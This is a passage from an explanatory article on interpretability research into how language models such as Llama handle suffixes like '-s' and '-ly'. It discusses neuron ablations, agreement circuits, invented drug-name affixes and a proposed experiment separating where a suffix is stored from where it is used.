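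Other groups are more fragile. In a seven-neuron group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

The researchers ran the same experiment on the "-s" group, which has 512 possible subsets. Their plot marks the subsets that keep two particular neurons, one in layer 0 and one in layer 1, which suggests that this pair accounts for much of the group's effect. They don't report the experiment for "-ly", so one of the eight "-ly" neurons may matter far more than the others.

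Even if a model depends almost entirely on one neuron for a suffix, that neuron might not be dedicated to it. The tests show how turning off the neuron affects "-ly" prompts, but not whether it also fires on unrelated text. Nick Cammarata, also at Goodfire, has argued that neurons with several unrelated jobs are rarer than researchers believed. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, his preliminary audit of the model Qwen3-32B found one main job for about 90% of neurons, with positive and negative activations counted separately. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the 2023 study, replied that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely.

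These results don't directly contradict the 2023 probes, which read only one layer at a time. The nine plural neurons are spread over seven layers, so no layer has more than three. If each neuron tracks the plural only roughly, and the signal becomes reliable only when their contributions are added, every single-layer probe could do badly. This explanation is weaker for "-ly", since at least four of its eight neurons must share a layer, and a probe on four or eight neurons might have found them. But Gurnee and colleagues studied Pythia, not Llama, and Pythia may have no such group of neurons.

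### Everything the tests leave running

The tests intervene only at the last position in a prompt and only in the chosen MLP layers. They therefore show only that, for one prediction, two layers can do without nearly all their neurons other than the eight "-ly" neurons. This is still surprising because deleting the first layer severely impaired the models Lad and colleagues tested, though they deleted its attention as well as its MLP.

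A group also has several chances to pass, because Shilov and colleagues tested every unbroken run in its list of layers. A group in seven layers could pass on any of 28 runs. To estimate how often groups would pass by chance, they shuffled neurons between groups while keeping each group's size and layers. In a trial on one million prompts, the real groups explained 9.94% of the test prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%. Passing on a handful of prompts is therefore weak evidence for a group. At least 100 passes with a consistent effect, as for "-s", are much harder to attribute to chance.

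In the full experiment, the groups explained 10.3% of prompts in at least one layer, 8.7% in four or more layers and 3.3% in twelve or more. Groups of at most 16 neurons explained 6.7%. For about nine predictions in ten, the search found no small group that accounts for even one layer, either because none exists or because the method missed it. The method can't find groups whose neurons act at different positions, and it assigns each neuron to only one group at each level of granularity.

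Rare behaviours are especially easy to miss, so the lack of a "re-" or "un-" group among the paper's examples is weak evidence about prefixes. Shilov and colleagues had a language model sort 5,281 of the groups by function. It classed only about 150 as grammar, a category that includes choosing word endings, but these accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that the sorted groups explained. The researchers speculate that a small group of neurons is worth having when a computation is frequent and needs an exact answer. Plural "-s" fits that description, but their search would be more likely to find frequent suffixes even if the idea were wrong.

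### From "parents" to "are"

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) took the more traditional approach of starting with a behaviour, subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, and looking for the neurons behind it. They used pairs of prompts such as "The parents", which calls for "are", and "The parent", which calls for "is". Some prompts had other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each of four sentence patterns, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs by how much their activations differed between the two prompts and how strongly that difference affected the verb. They kept the top neurons as a "circuit" and tested it on 40 new pairs.

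To test a circuit, they fixed all the other MLP neurons at their average activations and measured

faithfulness = (circuit − none) / (full model − none).

Each term is a margin, the score for the right verb minus the score for the wrong one, and "none" means every MLP neuron is fixed at its average. If the margin is 6 for the full model, 5.5 for the circuit and 1 for "none", faithfulness is 0.9. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results. Arora and colleagues counted a neuron once for each position where it mattered, so the number of different neurons may be smaller.

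Circuits built from SAE latents were no sparser than circuits built from neurons. Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse partly because they used the entries of the MLP layer's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons. Circuits built from those entries needed about 100 times as many units. An affix that looks spread across many entries of a layer's output could therefore depend on far fewer neurons.

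In the published examples, the plural subject differs from the singular by "-s" or "-ies". The circuit must therefore include any MLP neurons the model needs for reading that ending in these sentences, but it also includes those that pass along the subject's number and choose the verb. This explains why it is so much larger than the nine-neuron group for "-s", which only had to account for chosen layers at one position. Testing irregular plurals such as "children" would help separate the effect of the ending from that of plural meaning. The study also can't show how much the embedding contributes, because its formula subtracts the agreement the model achieves with every MLP neuron held at its average.

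Holding neurons at their average output disrupts a model less than zeroing them. Suppose a neuron outputs 1.2 after plural nouns and 0.8 after singular ones. Zeroing it after a plural removes 1.2, most of which has nothing to do with whether the noun is plural, while setting it to the average of 1.0 removes only 0.2. Zeroing may therefore have exaggerated how necessary the neurons are for "-s" and "-ly". In the "an" case, zeroing six random neurons had almost no effect, but those neurons may have had little activation to remove.

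### Invented drug names

A model may have learned a real word like "normally" as a whole and make no use of its suffix, but invented words rule this out. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) attached real drug-name affixes to meaningless stems. "Dimicillin" ends like the names of a class of antibiotics, while the control "dimiglimto" has no meaningful ending. Models often treated the names with real affixes as real drugs of the matching class.

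The researchers also measured how much models rely on the affix in the names of 653 real drugs. If a model gives the correct definition a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 when only the affix is real and 0.1 when neither part is, the affix score is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. On multiple-choice questions, the affix was the dominant source for 120 drugs in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and 206 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

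To find where the affix takes effect, Mo and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a question about "dimicillin", copied the activations at one layer and position into a run on "dimiglimto", and measured how much the probability of the antibiotic definition rose. They repeated this at every layer and position for 168 cases covering 56 affixes. The effect was strong at the last token of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10. In later layers it moved to the last token of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. Copying activations from a run with a real stem and a meaningless affix had much less effect.

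Unlike "normally", the invented names with these affixes aren't in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer has to split them. If the last token alone determined the affix, copying its activations at the very start of the network should already have worked. The effect was concentrated a little later, which suggests that attention first had to collect information from earlier tokens, though an average over 56 affixes could hide exceptions. Mo and colleagues also found no significant link between a drug's affix score and how well its tokens matched the boundary between stem and affix. So models seem able to use an affix even when the tokenizer splits it.

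Patching a whole vector doesn't show how many neurons wrote the useful part of it. The researchers found directions in the early to middle layers that could push the answer either way, but a direction can come from a few neurons or thousands. Their result shows where the affix has its effect, but not whether the affix needs a dedicated neuron.

### Storing a suffix and using it

The ablations of "-s" and "-ly" show that some predictions depend on a few neurons, but those neurons need not be where the model stores the suffix. Let z be 1 if the embedding marks a token as ending in "-ly" and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the neurons read z and produce a signal g, which is also 1 or 0, and the score for "distributed" includes

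c₁z + c₂g.

If c₁ is 0 and c₂ is 5, zeroing the neurons lowers "distributed" by five points, even though z is still in the residual stream and a probe could read it perfectly. The embedding stores the suffix, and the neurons turn it into something later layers use.

Two interventions could distinguish this from the alternatives. The first is to erase the suffix from the token embeddings, using Elazar and colleagues' removal method until no linear probe beats chance on held-out token types. The second is to leave the embeddings alone and silence the eight neurons. After each intervention, a researcher would train a new probe on the residual stream after layer 1, test it on held-out types, and check the model's predictions.

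| How the model handles the suffix | After erasing it from the embedding | After silencing the neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers read the embedding directly | Not readable, predictions change | Readable, predictions unchanged |
| The neurons translate what the embedding stores | Not readable, predictions change | Readable, predictions change |
| The neurons work the suffix out from the token's identity | Readable, predictions unchanged | Not readable, predictions change |

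If neither intervention changes the predictions, the model may have two independent routes, and the researcher would have to block both.

The erasure needs the control that Elazar and colleagues used, which removes the same number of random directions. Erasing the suffix may also remove the information that a word is an adverb, so the test should check that predictions stay the same after "often", an adverb without the suffix. Replacing the neurons' activations on "normally" with their activations on "normal" is a more precise test than zeroing them. If the neurons carry only the suffix, the model should then continue as it would after "normal".

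Silencing the neurons changes the predictions on prompts where the groups pass their tests, which rules out the first row of the table. Choosing between the other two rows requires the readability test, which Shilov and colleagues don't report.

For plurals, earlier evidence favours translation. Reif and colleagues got Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, to write a noun's plural by adding a fixed vector to the noun's embedding. This shows that a linear change to the embedding is enough to change how the model treats number, as expected if the "-s" neurons read a direction that is already there. Li and Subramani also found that inflection stayed readable throughout many models. The evidence is weaker for "-ly", because it makes new words, and Reif and colleagues' vectors mostly failed for changes of that kind. The missing test would be easy to run, because Shilov and colleagues have published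 their code and all eight "-ly" neurons are in the first two layers.
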